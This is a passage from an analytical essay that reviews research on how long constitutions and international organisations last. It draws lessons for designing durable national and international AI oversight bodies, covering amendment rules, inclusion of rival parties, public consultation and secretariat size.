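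Specificity is how many topics a constitution covers and in how much detail. Detailed rules make violations easier to recognise. Friedman reports three further arguments from the book. Detail can settle in advance some disputes that would otherwise put pressure on the bargain later. Negotiating detail takes effort, so the parties are less willing to abandon the result. Detail also gives groups a reason to keep the text up to date.

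These arguments should carry less weight than they seem to, because Elkins and colleagues predicted the opposite in the 2007 paper. They expected long constitutions to be harder to adapt and therefore to end sooner, but found that they lasted slightly longer. The book then listed specificity as one of three features that protect constitutions. This explanation may be right, but it came after the finding, so the finding is not a test of it.

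### What raised and lowered the risk

The paper's full model estimates the effects of crises, constitutional design and national circumstances together. It covers 185 countries, and each observation is one country in one year. These are some of its hazard ratios:

| Feature | Hazard ratio | What the ratio compares |
|---|---|---|
| Coup | 2.21 | The year of a coup and the next two years with other years |
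| Defeat in war | 1.52 | The year of a defeat with other years |
| Constitutional review | 0.57 | Constitutions that let judges review laws with those that do not |
| Length | 0.26 | The longest constitution with the shortest |
| Ease of amendment | 0.05 | The constitution that is easiest to amend with the hardest |

If a constitution's ordinary risk of ending is 4 per cent a year, a coup raises it to nearly 9 per cent. If half of the constitutions without constitutional review reach age 18, about 67 per cent of otherwise similar constitutions with it would be expected to do so.

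The very large ratio for ease of amendment compares the two ends of an index that runs from 0 to 1, and few real constitutions are that far apart. In a more realistic comparison by Elkins and colleagues, a constitution one standard deviation easier to amend than average has a 70 per cent chance of lasting 50 years, while one that is one standard deviation harder to amend than average has a 13 per cent chance. Even this gap implies that the flexible constitution's risk of ending in any year is less than a fifth of the rigid one's.

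According to Elkins and colleagues, more than half of constitutions survive even major shocks such as wars and coups. They suggest that good design may help, but their model does not test this directly. It estimates separate effects for coups and constitutional review and multiplies them, which assumes that review protects a constitution as much during a coup as at other times. Under that assumption, a constitution with review would face 1.26 times (2.21 × 0.57) the risk during a coup that one without review ordinarily faces.

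In the chapter *An Epidemiological Analysis of Constitutional Mortality*, Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2009) compare the effect of a constitution's design on its survival to that of motorcycle helmets, which by standard estimates reduce deaths by 39 per cent. They say design has "almost as dramatic an effect". But trust between politicians could explain both why a country lets its judges overrule them and why its constitution lasts.

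### When a public vote helps

The 2007 paper also tests whether public ratification helps a constitution last. Elkins and colleagues count a constitution as publicly ratified if its approval required a referendum or a convention that the public had elected. They expected this to add more legitimacy in democracies, so they let its effect vary with the country's score on the Polity scale, a standard measure of democracy. The hazard ratio for public ratification is:

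1.41 × 0.91^D

In countries with a democracy score of 0, public ratification goes with a 41 per cent higher risk that the constitution will end (a ratio of 1.41). Each extra point of democracy multiplies the ratio by 0.91, so it falls to 1 at a score of about 3.6 and to 0.55 at a score of 10. Public ratification therefore goes with a lower risk only in countries that score above about 3.6.

The meaning of a 3.6 score depends on which version of the scale the model uses. The paper's text describes a scale from 0 to 20, on which 3.6 is very undemocratic, so a public vote would help in all but the harshest dictatorships. But Elkins and colleagues conclude that ratification helps in democracies and not in autocracies. That conclusion fits better with the other common version of the scale, which runs from −10 to 10 and puts 3.6 somewhat above the middle. They use that version in a graph of six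 countries.

The threshold is also imprecise. The 0.91 figure is statistically significant only at the 10 per cent level, which is weak by the usual standards. Elkins and colleagues advise caution about such results because they filled gaps in their data with averages, which can make estimates look more certain than they are. If the true figure were 0.96, well within the margin of error, the threshold would rise from 3.6 to 8.4.

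They explain the pattern by arguing that a referendum in a dictatorship does not really confer legitimacy, since the voters have little choice. A government is unlikely to hold a referendum on an AI agency, but the same reasoning applies to milder forms of approval. If a ministry settles an agency's powers before asking companies and the public for their endorsement, getting it is weak evidence that they will defend the agency later.

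### Doubts about flexibility

The claim that easy amendment helps a constitution survive is the paper's most striking and most disputed result. The first difficulty is measuring flexibility, because the conditions that lead a country to amend its constitution also affect whether it replaces it. Rather than count amendments, Elkins and colleagues estimated how different amendment rules affect the yearly chance of an amendment, and used the predicted chance as their measure. They acknowledge that the uncertainty in this estimate should carry over into the final result, but they could not easily make the correction.

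Two of the three, Ginsburg and Melton, later became more doubtful about amendment rules, arguing in *Does the Constitutional Amendment Rule Matter at All?* (2014) that the choice of rule predicts constitutional change less well than a country's "amendment culture", meaning its shared attitudes towards amending the constitution. *The Determinants of Constitutional Amendability* (2016), a review essay, reports that they found flaws in several measures of amendment difficulty, including their own, and noted that the measures agree poorly with each other. It adds that Epstein and Martin, two specialists in empirical legal research, had severely criticised the book's methods. Tsebelis replies in *Constitutional Rigidity Matters* (2021) that amendment rules do matter and that the studies finding otherwise used the wrong variables and methods. But that dispute is about how often countries amend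 their constitutions, not how long the constitutions last.

Negretto studied how long constitutions survived in 18 Latin American countries from 1946 to 2008, counting only years in which parties competed in elections. Constitutions that countries amended more often were less likely to be replaced. The formal difficulty of amendment, measured by how many bodies had to approve a change, had no statistically clear effect. This supports the idea that constitutions last by adapting, but not the idea that founders can secure adaptation by writing an easy amendment rule. Brazil amended its constitution often, even though at least three parties usually had to agree. Where parties cannot agree, even an easy rule may go unused. Politicians may also bother to amend only a constitution they already intend to keep, so frequent amendment may not be what makes constitutions last, a problem that Elkins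 and colleagues wanted to avoid.

Flexibility does not seem to protect international organisations in the same way, which is another reason for doubt. The evidence on courts is more consistent. Negretto found, as Elkins and colleagues had, that constitutions last longer when judges have more power to interpret them. For an AI body, this suggests a mandate that is fairly hard to change and some freedom to update technical rules under court supervision. The agency could then revise a testing threshold without asking parliament to reopen the statute.

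Flexibility can also preserve a constitution by weakening it. In the 1990s and early 2000s, presidents in Brazil, Argentina and Colombia secured amendments that let them run again. Elkins and colleagues' definition counts these constitutions as survivors, but each survived by losing a limit on the president it was supposed to restrain. An AI agency could last in the same way if parliament kept its name, staff and budget but took away its power to delay a model.

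### The United States and Norway

The two oldest national constitutions still in force both date from periods of crisis. The American one lacks most of what the theory recommends. A small group of men wrote it in disregard of their instructions, it contains little detail, and an amendment normally needs two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states. Another chapter of the book containing *What Makes Constitutions Endure?* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, 2009) compares it to Jeanne Calment, a Frenchwoman who lived to 122 despite eating about two pounds of chocolate a week and still smoking at 117. Ginsburg and Melton (2014), in *Norway's Enduring Constitution*, think the American constitution survived because the courts took over much of the work of updating it, which courts in most countries are neither able nor willing to do.

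Norway is their preferred model, although its founders had even less time. In 1814 Sweden expected to receive Norway from Denmark as a reward for helping to defeat Napoleon, and Swedish troops were on their way home from the war. A Norwegian assembly met at Eidsvoll and adopted a constitution on 17 May. By November, Norway had accepted a union with Sweden under the Swedish king, but it kept the constitution, amended to fit the union.

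Norway's assembly was representative despite the crisis. Local parishes elected its 112 members, 37 of whom were peasants. The constitution it wrote was also specific. Only three of the 37 national constitutions written between 1789 and 1814 were longer, and 19 of its 110 articles dealt with succession and regency, the questions most likely to cause trouble in a monarchy. One parliament must propose an amendment, and the parliament chosen at the next election must approve it by a two-thirds majority. Norwegians amended the constitution rarely at first and much more often after 1850. Scholars have counted 316 amendments, many of which extended the right to vote or reduced the power of the state church.

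Norway's later history also shows how people can use a text to coordinate. In the 1870s and 1880s the king and parliament fought over whether his ministers had to answer to parliament. The constitution did not say whether he could permanently block an amendment, and parliament impeached the ministers who had advised him that he could. Both sides used procedures they accepted. Supreme Court judges who supported the king still took part in the impeachment court, and the king eventually gave way. In 1940 another king, Haakon VII, refused German demands to recognise Vidkun Quisling's puppet government and told his cabinet he would abdicate if they advised him to agree. Ginsburg and Melton stress that wise decisions like these helped save the constitution, and that good design alone would not have been enough.

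The constitutions of Norway and the United States were written in crises and have lasted, but two cases are not enough to estimate how often that happens. They are the only two still in force of the 37 constitutions written from 1789 to 1814. Elkins and colleagues point out that the French constitution of 1791, also written in upheaval, lasted little more than a year. Ginsburg and Melton also report that only 14 of more than 900 constitutions have reached the age of 100. This count makes longevity look even rarer than it is, because constitutions adopted after 1914 could not have reached 100 by the time they wrote.

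### What the data cannot say about founding in calm

For AI oversight, the most useful comparison would be between constitutions written during crises and those written outside them, but the 2007 paper does not make it. The coups, wars and conflicts in its model occur during a constitution's life, and a coup in the twentieth year is not evidence of whether the constitution was written during a crisis.

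Elkins and colleagues report that about half of the new constitutions in the data came into force within three years of a change of regime. The estimate that half of constitutions end by age 18 therefore largely reflects constitutions that followed an upheaval. It suggests that being founded in a crisis does not guarantee that a constitution will last, but without a matching figure for those founded in calm periods, nobody can say whether a crisis shortens a constitution's life.

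Elkins and colleagues use two rough measures of conditions at drafting as signs of how inclusive the drafting was. One is whether a foreign power occupied the country at the time or in the two years before. The paper finds no clear effect of occupation, but Friedman reports that in the book, constitutions written under occupation proved less stable. Even if the book is right, the crisis may not be the reason. An occupying army can enforce a constitution while it stays, but after it leaves, few local people may feel bound to defend what it helped to write.

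The other measure is how far the country moved towards democracy around the time of adoption. Each point of movement is associated with a 4 per cent lower risk, so a country that moved ten points would have about a third less risk. Elkins and colleagues call the support for this marginal. If the effect is real, a democratic opening is a better time to write a constitution than a military occupation, though both are turbulent.

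Later studies have added other explanations without closing the gap. *An Examination of the Long-Term Determinants of Constitutional Endurance* (Kyriacou and López Velásquez, 2015) extends the analysis to geography, diversity and historical legacies. Negretto comes closest to measuring conditions at the founding, with a score for the breadth of the coalition that enacted each constitution. The score is 0 for unelected authorities, 1 for an assembly controlled by one party, 2 for a two-party coalition and 3 for a broader coalition. Constitutions enacted by broader coalitions had a lower risk of replacement, but the effect was statistically clear in only one of the two versions of the model. The score also doesn't measure whether the coalition reached agreement in calm conditions.

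If including more parties does help, founders who act before a crisis have an opportunity, because they have time to do it. But they also face Elster's problem that parties without an urgent reason to agree may never do so. Negretto also found that constitutions lasted longer when they shared power more widely, for instance through limits on re-election and independent judges. Such rules may make agreement worth keeping, because parties that lose an election still have something to protect. An AI body whose board includes members chosen by the opposition might gain defenders in the same way, although nobody has tested this on agencies.

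New Hampshire's first two constitutions allow a small comparison within one American state. In January 1776, with the royal governor gone and war under way, the assembly adopted a constitution that was little more than an outline. It did not ask the people to approve the document and included no procedure for amending it. A convention began drafting a replacement in 1778, but voters in town meetings rejected that draft in 1779. They rejected another after a second convention met in 1781. The second convention kept revising the text to meet the towns' objections until it won the necessary two-thirds. The new constitution, which is still in force, took effect in June 1784.

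Friedman, who tells this story, calls the essay a thought experiment and its evidence anecdotal. The war also lasted through most of the drafting, so the second constitution was hardly written in calm conditions. But the drafters had time, because the meagre 1776 constitution kept a government running for eight years while the towns argued about what should replace it.

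## What participation in drafting achieves

New Hampshire's towns could reject a draft constitution, and they did so until the convention changed the text. Most citizens who take part in constitution-making today have much less power. They send in suggestions or speak at meetings, and the drafters decide what to use. Martin (2025), in *Elite Fractures, Public Capture*, counts this kind of consultation in 121 of the 300 national constitutions adopted between 1974 and 2021, some of them in harsh dictatorships.

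The founders of an AI oversight body could fairly easily publish a draft statute and invite comments. Giving rival parties and the main organised groups a real part in the drafting, which researchers call group inclusion, would be harder. Three large studies help to compare the two approaches by measuring levels of democracy in countries after they adopted a constitution. The studies don't measure how long the constitution lasted or whether people believed in it, so they are only indirect evidence about durability and legitimacy.

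Eisenstadt, LeVan and Maboudi (2015), in *When Talk Trumps Text*, concluded that citizen participation makes countries more democratic, especially when it comes early. Eisenstadt and Maboudi (2019) later found, in *Being There Is Half the Battle*, that including organised groups matters more than involving large numbers of people. Negretto and Sánchez-Talanquer (2021), in *Constitutional Origins and Liberal Democracy*, attributed gains in democracy to agreement among rival political elites.

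| Study | Constitutions | What it compares | Measure of later democracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eisenstadt and colleagues | 138 in 118 countries, 1974–2011 | Open and closed drafting, debate and ratification | Two general indexes, for up to ten years afterwards |
| Eisenstadt and Maboudi | 195 worldwide, over about 40 years | Group inclusion and popular participation | Change in the level of democracy |
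| Negretto and Sánchez-Talanquer | 128 adopted or mainly in force under democracy, 1900–2015 | Agreement among rivals, public consultation and referendums | An index of liberal democracy, ten years before and after |

### Open drafting

Eisenstadt and colleagues divided the making of each constitution into drafting, debate and ratification, and scored each stage as closed, mixed or open. A stage was closed if the executive or a ruling party controlled it, and open if the public had a meaningful chance to shape it. Total scores ran from 0 to 6, with an average of 2.5. They compared each country's total with its later score on the −10 to 10 version of the Polity scale. After controlling for earlier democracy, wealth, foreign aid and several other conditions, they found that each extra point of openness was associated with a Polity score 1.2 points higher in the first three years and 1.6 points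 higher in years eight to ten.

When Eisenstadt and colleagues separated the stages of constitution-making, only open drafting had a consistently clear effect. Democracy improved in 82 per cent of the cases with open drafting, but in only 45 per cent of those where the public took part only in the later stages. They call closed drafting an "original sin" that a referendum at the end is unlikely to correct. Their December 2015 correction adds missing names to a reference and changes no results. Their 2017 book, *Constituents before Assembly*, extends the data to 2014 and again stresses the earliest stage.

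The finding rests on few cases, since only 17 constitutions had open drafting and missing data reduced the main comparisons to between 63 and 78 constitutions. How often democracy rose after a new constitution also depends heavily on the index used. On the Polity scale, democracy rose after 73 of the new constitutions and fell or stayed level after 45. On the other index, which combines several ratings, it rose after 51 and fell after 72.

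It is also hard to tell cause from effect, because a country that is already becoming more democratic is more likely to open its drafting. Eisenstadt and colleagues tried to get around this by looking at general strikes in the three years before adoption. They assumed that strikes push rulers to open the drafting but affect later democracy in no other way. If so, any extra democracy that follows strikes must have come through the drafting. The assumption is doubtful, since a general strike can also bring down a dictator or strengthen the unions that will resist the next one. Eisenstadt and colleagues themselves suggest that leaders who open the drafting tend to be more serious democrats, so open drafting may be partly a sign of their intentions.

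In an earlier version of their paper, Negretto and Sánchez Talanquer (2018) also objected to the scoring. Drafting counted as open if civil society had systematic input, if the process was very transparent, or if voters had freely elected a special body of drafters. Under the last criterion, a constitution that elected politicians wrote among themselves could score as highly as one based on hundreds of public meetings. The 2015 result therefore cannot separate the effect of public participation from that of having elected drafters.

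### Groups and rival parties

Eisenstadt and Maboudi begin with the consultations in Iceland from 2010, Egypt in 2012 and Chile in 2016, which they describe as the most widespread ever held. None led to a stable new constitution. Iceland never ratified its draft, Chile's politicians never negotiated one, and Egypt's constitution lasted no more than six months. Across the 195 constitutions they studied, group inclusion was associated with larger gains in democracy than popular participation was.

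They explain this by arguing that people's views need advocates. Someone who writes to the drafters about tenants' rights has no influence once the drafters start trading clauses. A tenants' union that takes part in the drafting can refuse the trade or ask for something in return.

Their sharpest contrast is between Egypt and Tunisia. *Constitutions, Civil Society, and Democratization in the Arab World* reports that more people took part in Egypt than in Tunisia, but that members walked out of the Egyptian assembly and crowds protested just days before the referendum. This contrast may reflect hindsight, because the 2017 book had used both countries as examples of popular constitution-making. The failures in Iceland and Chile are also illustrations, since the statistics cover only constitutions that came into force.

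Tunisia later showed that a gain in democracy can be short-lived. Eisenstadt and Maboudi had cited its 2014 constitution as an example of successful inclusion. In May 2022 President Kais Saied appointed a committee to draft a replacement, but then published a text that he seems to have written alone. Voters approved it that July in a referendum that the online magazine Jadaliyya called undemocratic.

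Negretto and Sánchez-Talanquer used a narrower and clearer test. They asked whether at least two independent political forces had to agree before the constitution could pass. This was true in 71 of their 128 cases. In the other 57, a single party or the executive could pass the text alone. They then tracked each country's score on an index of liberal democracy, which runs from 0 to 1 and rates civil liberties, the courts and other limits on executive power.

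Their difference-in-differences method compares how much two groups changed. According to their online appendix, the average score rose from 0.234 to 0.503 where rivals had to agree, a gain of 0.269. Where one force could act alone, it rose from 0.208 to 0.319, a gain of 0.111. If both groups would otherwise have improved by the same amount, agreement accounts for the 0.158 difference between the gains. Nobody can test that condition directly, although the two groups started from similar levels.

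Much of the difference seems to have other causes. When Negretto and Sánchez-Talanquer also controlled for party competition, the strength of civil society and several other conditions, their estimate fell to 0.065 but remained statistically significant. Public consultation and referendums had no clear effect on liberal democracy in either calculation. Agreement between two political forces did as well as agreement among three or more.

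The benefit of agreement also faded. In the 2018 version, it was statistically clear for the first six years in one model and the first four in another. Negretto and Sánchez-Talanquer had expected this, because rival parties protect a constitution while each is strong enough to resist the other, but a party that becomes dominant can break the agreement. But the sample is small, so a weak effect could last longer without being detected.

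Eisenstadt and colleagues found no such fading. Differences in the samples may explain part of the disagreement. Eisenstadt and colleagues included constitutions that dictatorships imposed, such as China's in 1978, so their study partly compares dictatorships with other governments. Negretto and Sánchez-Talanquer left out constitutions that were in force mainly under dictatorship. Their sample is more relevant to an AI body in a democracy, where the choice is usually between a law that one party passes alone and one that rivals negotiate.

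Their explanation also fits the theory that constitutions survive when people can act together to defend them. Citizens rarely organise themselves against a government that breaks the rules. But an opposition party has lawyers, seats in parliament and supporters it can call on, and it has a reason to use them if it helped write the rules.

### What taking part does to trust

Uganda invited its citizens to help make its 1995 constitution. The political scientist Devra Moehler surveyed Ugandans to find out how taking part had affected their opinions, and published the results in *Distrusting Democrats* (2008). *A Fair Process Matters* (Hirschl and Hudson 2024) reports that taking part had not made people see the constitution as more legitimate. Eisenstadt and colleagues add that it had taught them about democracy but also made them more sceptical of their government.

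Such scepticism can be healthy, because people who know what a testing body promised to do are more likely to notice when it stops doing it. But a new agency that consults widely should not expect participants to be grateful. Moehler's survey is also limited because it measured only support for the constitution, and someone can accept a constitution's authority without liking it.

*From Public Participation to Constitutional Legitimacy* (Maboudi and Nadi, 2022) reports a more encouraging result from a 2014 survey of 1,220 Tunisians. Those who had taken part in the drafting were more likely to say that the constitution expressed their values, and the link was stronger for people who had done more. But "taking part" could mean only following the news, and just 6 per cent had attended a meeting about the drafting. People who already liked the new constitution may also have been more likely to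 attend meetings. Hirschl and Hudson avoided this problem by randomly assigning people to different versions of an invented drafting process. They found that taking part did little to increase support, while signs that the process was fair increased it.

One likely source of disappointment is that public suggestions seldom change the text. Hudson's earlier research found that they change it mainly where political parties are weak or uninvolved. In 1995, one South African who had sent in ideas wrote the drafters a series of letters complaining that the ideas had no effect.

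Martin argues that politicians organise consultations to build support for a project they already favour. In democracies, the usual organisers are majorities that control the drafting, especially newcomers who want to break with the existing order. In dictatorships, they are ruling coalitions that want to protect their share of power. More than 400,000 Eritreans joined debates on a draft constitution in the 1990s, before their country became one of the world's most repressive dictatorships. A large turnout is therefore poor evidence that an institution has support beyond the people who designed it.

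### Sweden, Iceland and Chile

Sweden is the obvious model for founders who act before a crisis. It replaced its 1809 constitution without a war, a revolution or an economic collapse. A commission with members from the main parties worked from 1954 to 1963, and a second one from 1966 to 1972. In 1971 the parties agreed to keep the king but remove his political powers. Parliament approved the new constitution in 1973. An election then gave the two rival blocs 175 seats each, and the new parliament approved the text again in 1974.

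Negretto and Sánchez Talanquer count the Swedish case as a model of cooperation between elites, and they note that ordinary citizens had no direct part in it. The case is also a partial answer to Elster's second paradox. The parties agreed without a crisis, but they took almost two decades, and they could take that long because the old constitution still worked.

Iceland's attempt was much less calm, coming after the collapse of the country's banks in 2008 had destroyed much of the public's trust in politicians. In 2010 voters elected 25 people, who ran as individuals rather than for parties, to write a new constitution. The Supreme Court annulled the election because of flaws in the voting procedure, so parliament appointed almost all of the winners to a council instead. The council published its drafts online and took comments through social media. In an advisory referendum in October 2012,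 two-thirds of voters supported using its text as the basis of a new constitution. Parliament did not adopt the text before the election of April 2013. By then the worst of the economic emergency was over, and the parties that won had little interest in the text.

In both Sweden and Iceland, two successive parliaments had to approve the text, with an election in between. But the Swedish parties were voting on their own compromise, while the Icelandic parties were voting on a text written by outsiders, with new rules for parliamentary elections that would have affected their own seats. Public support in Iceland could not make up for the lack of agreement among the parties, because the people with the power to adopt the draft had not helped to write it.

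Chile has tried to replace its constitution in both calm and turbulent conditions. In 2016, when there was no national emergency, thousands of Chileans discussed a new constitution in organised local meetings, but the politicians never agreed on a draft. In October 2019 mass protests broke out, and a year later 78 per cent of voters chose to replace the constitution that the military government had introduced in 1980. The right won less than a third of the seats in the convention that voters then elected, too few to block articles by itself, since each needed a two-thirds majority. In September 2022, 62 per cent of voters rejected the convention's draft.

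The second attempt came in a quieter period. Congress appointed a commission of experts, which wrote a first text that both left and right supported. But this time the right won more than three-fifths of the seats in the elected council, enough to rewrite the text without the left. In December 2023, 56 per cent of voters rejected the council's draft too. The old constitution, with its many amendments, is still in force.

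Agreement among rivals explains these results better than how calm the setting was. Sweden and Chile in 2016 were both calm, but only Sweden got a constitution. Agreement was missing in Iceland and in all three Chilean attempts. Other explanations are possible. Chilean voters may have disliked particular clauses or wanted to punish the government of the day, and Sweden had disciplined parties with long experience of compromise. Parties that can agree on a text may also be the kind to respect almost any text.

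None of these failures shows that public participation does harm. South Africa and, in 1991, Colombia combined it with a deal between rivals. In Italy, voters abolished the monarchy in a referendum, and Christian Democrats, Socialists and Communists then supported the 1948 constitution. Negretto and Sánchez Talanquer think that participation can be useful when it accompanies such an agreement, but is unlikely to improve liberal democracy by itself.

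### Whom to include when founding an agency

For a national AI body, the most important rivals are the parties that take turns in government. Given Lewis's findings on changes of power, the body needs the support of the party out of office when it is founded.

Suppose a government receives 30,000 comments on its plan for a testing body and then passes the law with only its own votes. Three years later the opposition wins an election and proposes to close the body. The people who commented have no organisation, and most of them never learned what happened to their suggestions. Suppose instead that the opposition had helped to negotiate the law, and had traded its votes for lighter rules for small developers and the right to choose two board members. It could still close the body after the election, but it would lose those concessions and have to explain why it had voted for the law. Nobody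 has tested this on AI agencies, but the reasoning is the same as in the finding on constitutions.

Other organised groups matter because they can supply information, complain effectively and put pressure on legislators. For an AI oversight body, these would include the companies that train the largest models, smaller developers, unions in occupations that AI is changing, civil liberties organisations, and the hospitals and banks that would suffer from an AI-assisted attack. Including them means letting them bargain over the mandate before the ministry settles it.

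The companies need separate treatment because the body will regulate them. If they can veto its powers, they may agree only to a body that cannot refuse them anything. Negretto and Sánchez-Talanquer studied political forces with different bases of support in society, so a deal between a ministry and two large AI companies would not count as agreement among rivals. They found that two forces did as well as three or more, so two parties that regularly replace each other in office may be enough. This helps founders who are short of time, because fewer parties can reach agreement more easily.

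An open comment period adds little legitimacy. It usually begins after the main decisions, it gives nobody a veto, and the best-organised companies can write the longest and most expert replies. The public does not seem to value it highly. *Valuing Administrative Democracy*, by Feinstein and Walters, reports experiments with 5,805 Americans on how federal agencies make rules. Ordinary comment periods improved participants' opinions of an agency the least. Opinions improved more when the agency sought out groups that might otherwise have stayed silent, or brought people with opposing interests together to work on a proposal. Comments are still worth collecting, because outsiders can spot technical mistakes, and an agency that explains which suggestions it accepted gives people some evidence that it listened.

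Founders should also expect a political agreement to weaken. The benefit that Negretto and Sánchez Talanquer measured was clear for only four to six years, which in many countries is little more than one parliamentary term. If something similar happens with agencies, a cross-party vote at the founding might protect an AI body through its first change of government but not its third. Parties would then need new reasons to support it, and opposition seats on the board could be one, provided that after every election they pass to whichever party has just lost power.

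## Which international organisations survive

An unpopular national agency may find defenders in the opposition party, but an international organisation depends on governments that may have little in common. Those governments can dissolve it by agreement or stop taking part. Political scientists long assumed that governments rarely did either, and in 1998 Susan Strange published an essay on why international organisations never die.

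International organisations die fairly often. In *Death of international organizations*, Eilstrup-Sangiovanni (2018) traced 561 organisations that governments founded between 1815 and 2005, and found that 218 (39 per cent) had ceased to exist by 2015. She counted only formal organisations with at least three member states, regular meetings and budgets, and a permanent headquarters or staff.

Not all of these endings were failures, since in nearly half the cases some of the work continued elsewhere. Successors replaced 61 of the organisations, and another 40 merged with or joined others. Of the rest, members dissolved 58 and let 48 lapse through inactivity, and four expired with their founding treaties.

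### Age, size and scope

The 218 defunct organisations lasted 23 years on average, and about half ended within 20 years of their founding. These figures exclude organisations still running. Debre and Dijkstra (2020), in *Institutional design for a post-liberal order*, included survivors and put the median lifespan at about 65 years, compared with 18 or 19 for national constitutions. Both studies found that the risk of ending is highest in the first few decades. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni found that it falls after about age 30 and levels off at around 50.

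If AI bodies follow the same pattern, those founded since 2023 are at their most vulnerable age. But growing older may not make any particular body safer. Take a hypothetical group of 50 weak organisations, each with a 10 per cent risk of ending each year, and 50 strong ones, each with a 1 per cent risk. After 20 years, about six weak ones and 41 strong ones remain. The average risk has fallen from 5.5 per cent to about 2 per cent because most of the weak organisations have ended, while the risk to each survivor is unchanged.

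The First World War offers a small check on this. Of the 47 organisations that existed in 1914, 16 ended during the war or in the decade after the peace settlement. Those 16 were 22 years old on average in 1914, and the survivors were 23. But the survivors had twice as many members on average (14 compared with 7), and many did technical work, such as standardising postal rates or weights and measures. Only two of the 19 technical organisations ended, compared with nine of the 12 European regional ones.

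Over the full two centuries, organisations with more member states were also more likely to survive. Each extra member was associated with a risk of termination about 3 per cent lower, and ten extra members with a risk about 27 per cent lower. But Eilstrup-Sangiovanni used each organisation's last recorded membership, and she warns that successful organisations attract members while failing ones lose them.

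Her conclusions about scope and open membership are less secure. She argues that organisations with many functions outlast narrow ones because they can turn to other work when demand for one service falls. Yet in her statistical model, narrow organisations had a slightly lower risk of dying than broad ones, and the difference was not statistically clear. Organisations open to all states died less often than restricted ones in a simple comparison, but restricted ones had the lower risk in the model. Nearly all open organisations are also global, so the effects of the two features are hard to separate. A later study reran the model on newer data and found no clear effect of scope or membership rules. Founders of an international AI body therefore have little statistical guidance on whether to give it one task or many.

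### The effect of a large secretariat

Debre and Dijkstra looked more closely at how organisations are built. They sampled 150 organisations from a standard list of 534, keeping the list's proportions of policy fields and regions, and made sure to include prominent bodies such as the United Nations and the International Monetary Fund (IMF). They followed each organisation from its founding, in 1815 at the earliest, until it ended or until 2014.

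The study distinguished three ways an organisation could end. It died if nothing took over from it and it fell below three members, held no full meeting for ten years or lost its secretariat. It was replaced if its work passed to a new organisation, as when the World Trade Organization took over from the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade. It was integrated if it became part of an existing organisation, as when the Schengen border agreement became part of the European Union. By 2014, 36 of the 150 organisations had died, 16 had been replaced, 9 had been integrated and 89 were still running.

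They used a Cox model, a common form of survival analysis. Each time an organisation dies, the model compares it with the others still running at the same age. It estimates a hazard ratio for each feature without assuming how risk changes with age. For estimates of the risk of death, organisations that were replaced or integrated drop out of the comparison when that happens.

Debre and Dijkstra were mainly interested in staff size. They called a secretariat large if it had more than 50 permanent employees, which is about the median. Smaller secretariats mostly organise meetings, translate documents and give legal advice, while larger ones usually also have divisions that work on policy. Organisations with more members do not always have more staff. The Wassenaar Arrangement, through which 42 states coordinate their export controls, had 13 staff, while a plant and animal health organisation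 founded by eight Latin American states had 300.

Each effect in a Cox model is estimated as a coefficient, and raising e (about 2.718) to the power of that coefficient gives the hazard ratio. The coefficient for a large secretariat was −2.22 from 1945 to 2014, which gives a hazard ratio of about 0.11, and −1.46 over the full period, which gives about 0.23. The ranges in the table are calculated from the published standard errors and cover the values reasonably compatible with the data.

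| Feature | Period | Coefficient | Hazard ratio for death | 95 per cent range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large secretariat | 1945–2014 | −2.22 | 0.11 | 0.02 to 0.59 |
| Large secretariat | 1815–2014 | −1.46 | 0.23 | 0.07 to 0.80 |
| Flexible treaty | 1945–2014 | 0.12 | 1.13 | 0.37 to 3.4 |
| Flexible treaty | 1815–2014 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.43 to 2.3 |

Suppose that organisations with small secretariats face a 2 per cent risk of death each year. About 36 per cent of them would still exist after 50 years. If the annual risk for organisations with large secretariats were 0.23 times as high, about 79 per cent of them would survive that long. If it were 0.11 times as high, about 90 per cent would.

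The ranges are wide because only four large organisations in the sample died: the League of Nations, the Rhineland Commission (which supervised the occupation of western Germany after the First World War), the Soviet bloc's economic council, and the Intergovernmental Bureau for Informatics. A few more deaths would have changed the estimate a lot.

A large staff did not protect organisations from being replaced; the strength of the treaty mattered more. Organisations with developed powers, such as ways to settle disputes or enforce decisions, had about a fifth of the risk of replacement that others had. Debre and Dijkstra suggest that governments hesitate to negotiate such arrangements twice, and that staff may not resist a replacement that offers them jobs.

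### Whether staff cause survival

Governments may hire more people for the bodies they already intend to keep, so a large staff may reflect their commitment rather than help a body survive. Debre and Dijkstra acknowledge this possibility and claim only an association between staff size and survival.

The study used staff numbers from the last year on record, so an organisation that lost its employees before closing would look as if it had died because it was small. To check for this, the study went through older yearbooks, decade by decade from the 1950s. Only two organisations in the sample had lost staff, and only six had grown past the threshold of 50, so staff losses before closure probably explain little of the result. The check does not rule out that governments gave large staffs from the start to the organisations they valued most.

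Missing records are a more serious weakness. Exact staff numbers were available for only 100 of the 150 organisations, and most of the rest had failed. If older descriptions gave no sign of a large staff, Debre and Dijkstra coded the organisation as small. Most of these guesses may be right, but any mistakes would tend to make small organisations look more fragile than they were.

The data also allow a rough test of the commitment explanation. If staff size only reflected how much governments had invested in an organisation, its effect should shrink once the model accounts for the powers they gave the organisation. The effect barely shrank, from −2.31 to −2.22. But powers written into a treaty show what governments wanted at the founding, which may differ from their willingness to keep paying.

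An organisation's staff can sometimes act to save it. When the United States announced in 2018 that it would stop funding the UN agency for Palestinian refugees, the agency campaigned for other governments to give more and kept operating. But staff cannot always prevent closure. The International Refugee Organization had nearly 2,900 international staff in 1949, and governments still closed it in 1952, largely because they thought its task was finished.

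A large secretariat probably helps an organisation survive, but by less than a ratio of 0.11 implies. To gain this protection, an AI body would need staff who can do something that member governments want and cannot easily do themselves, such as running difficult tests on new models. Simply having more than 50 employees would not be enough.

### Why flexible treaties show no clear benefit

Debre and Dijkstra found that flexibility had no significant effect on whether an organisation died or was replaced, although they had expected flexible organisations to last longer. They gave each founding treaty one point for each of four features: an escape or withdrawal clause, a loosely worded mandate, an amendment procedure or expiry date, and majority voting. They counted treaties with three or four points as flexible.

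Majority voting was a partial exception. Organisations that used it had a high risk of death in their first years, but after roughly a decade their risk fell below that of organisations that decided by consensus. This may be because stable voting coalitions take time to form. Of the 60 organisations with majority voting, 12 died, at an average age of about 15.

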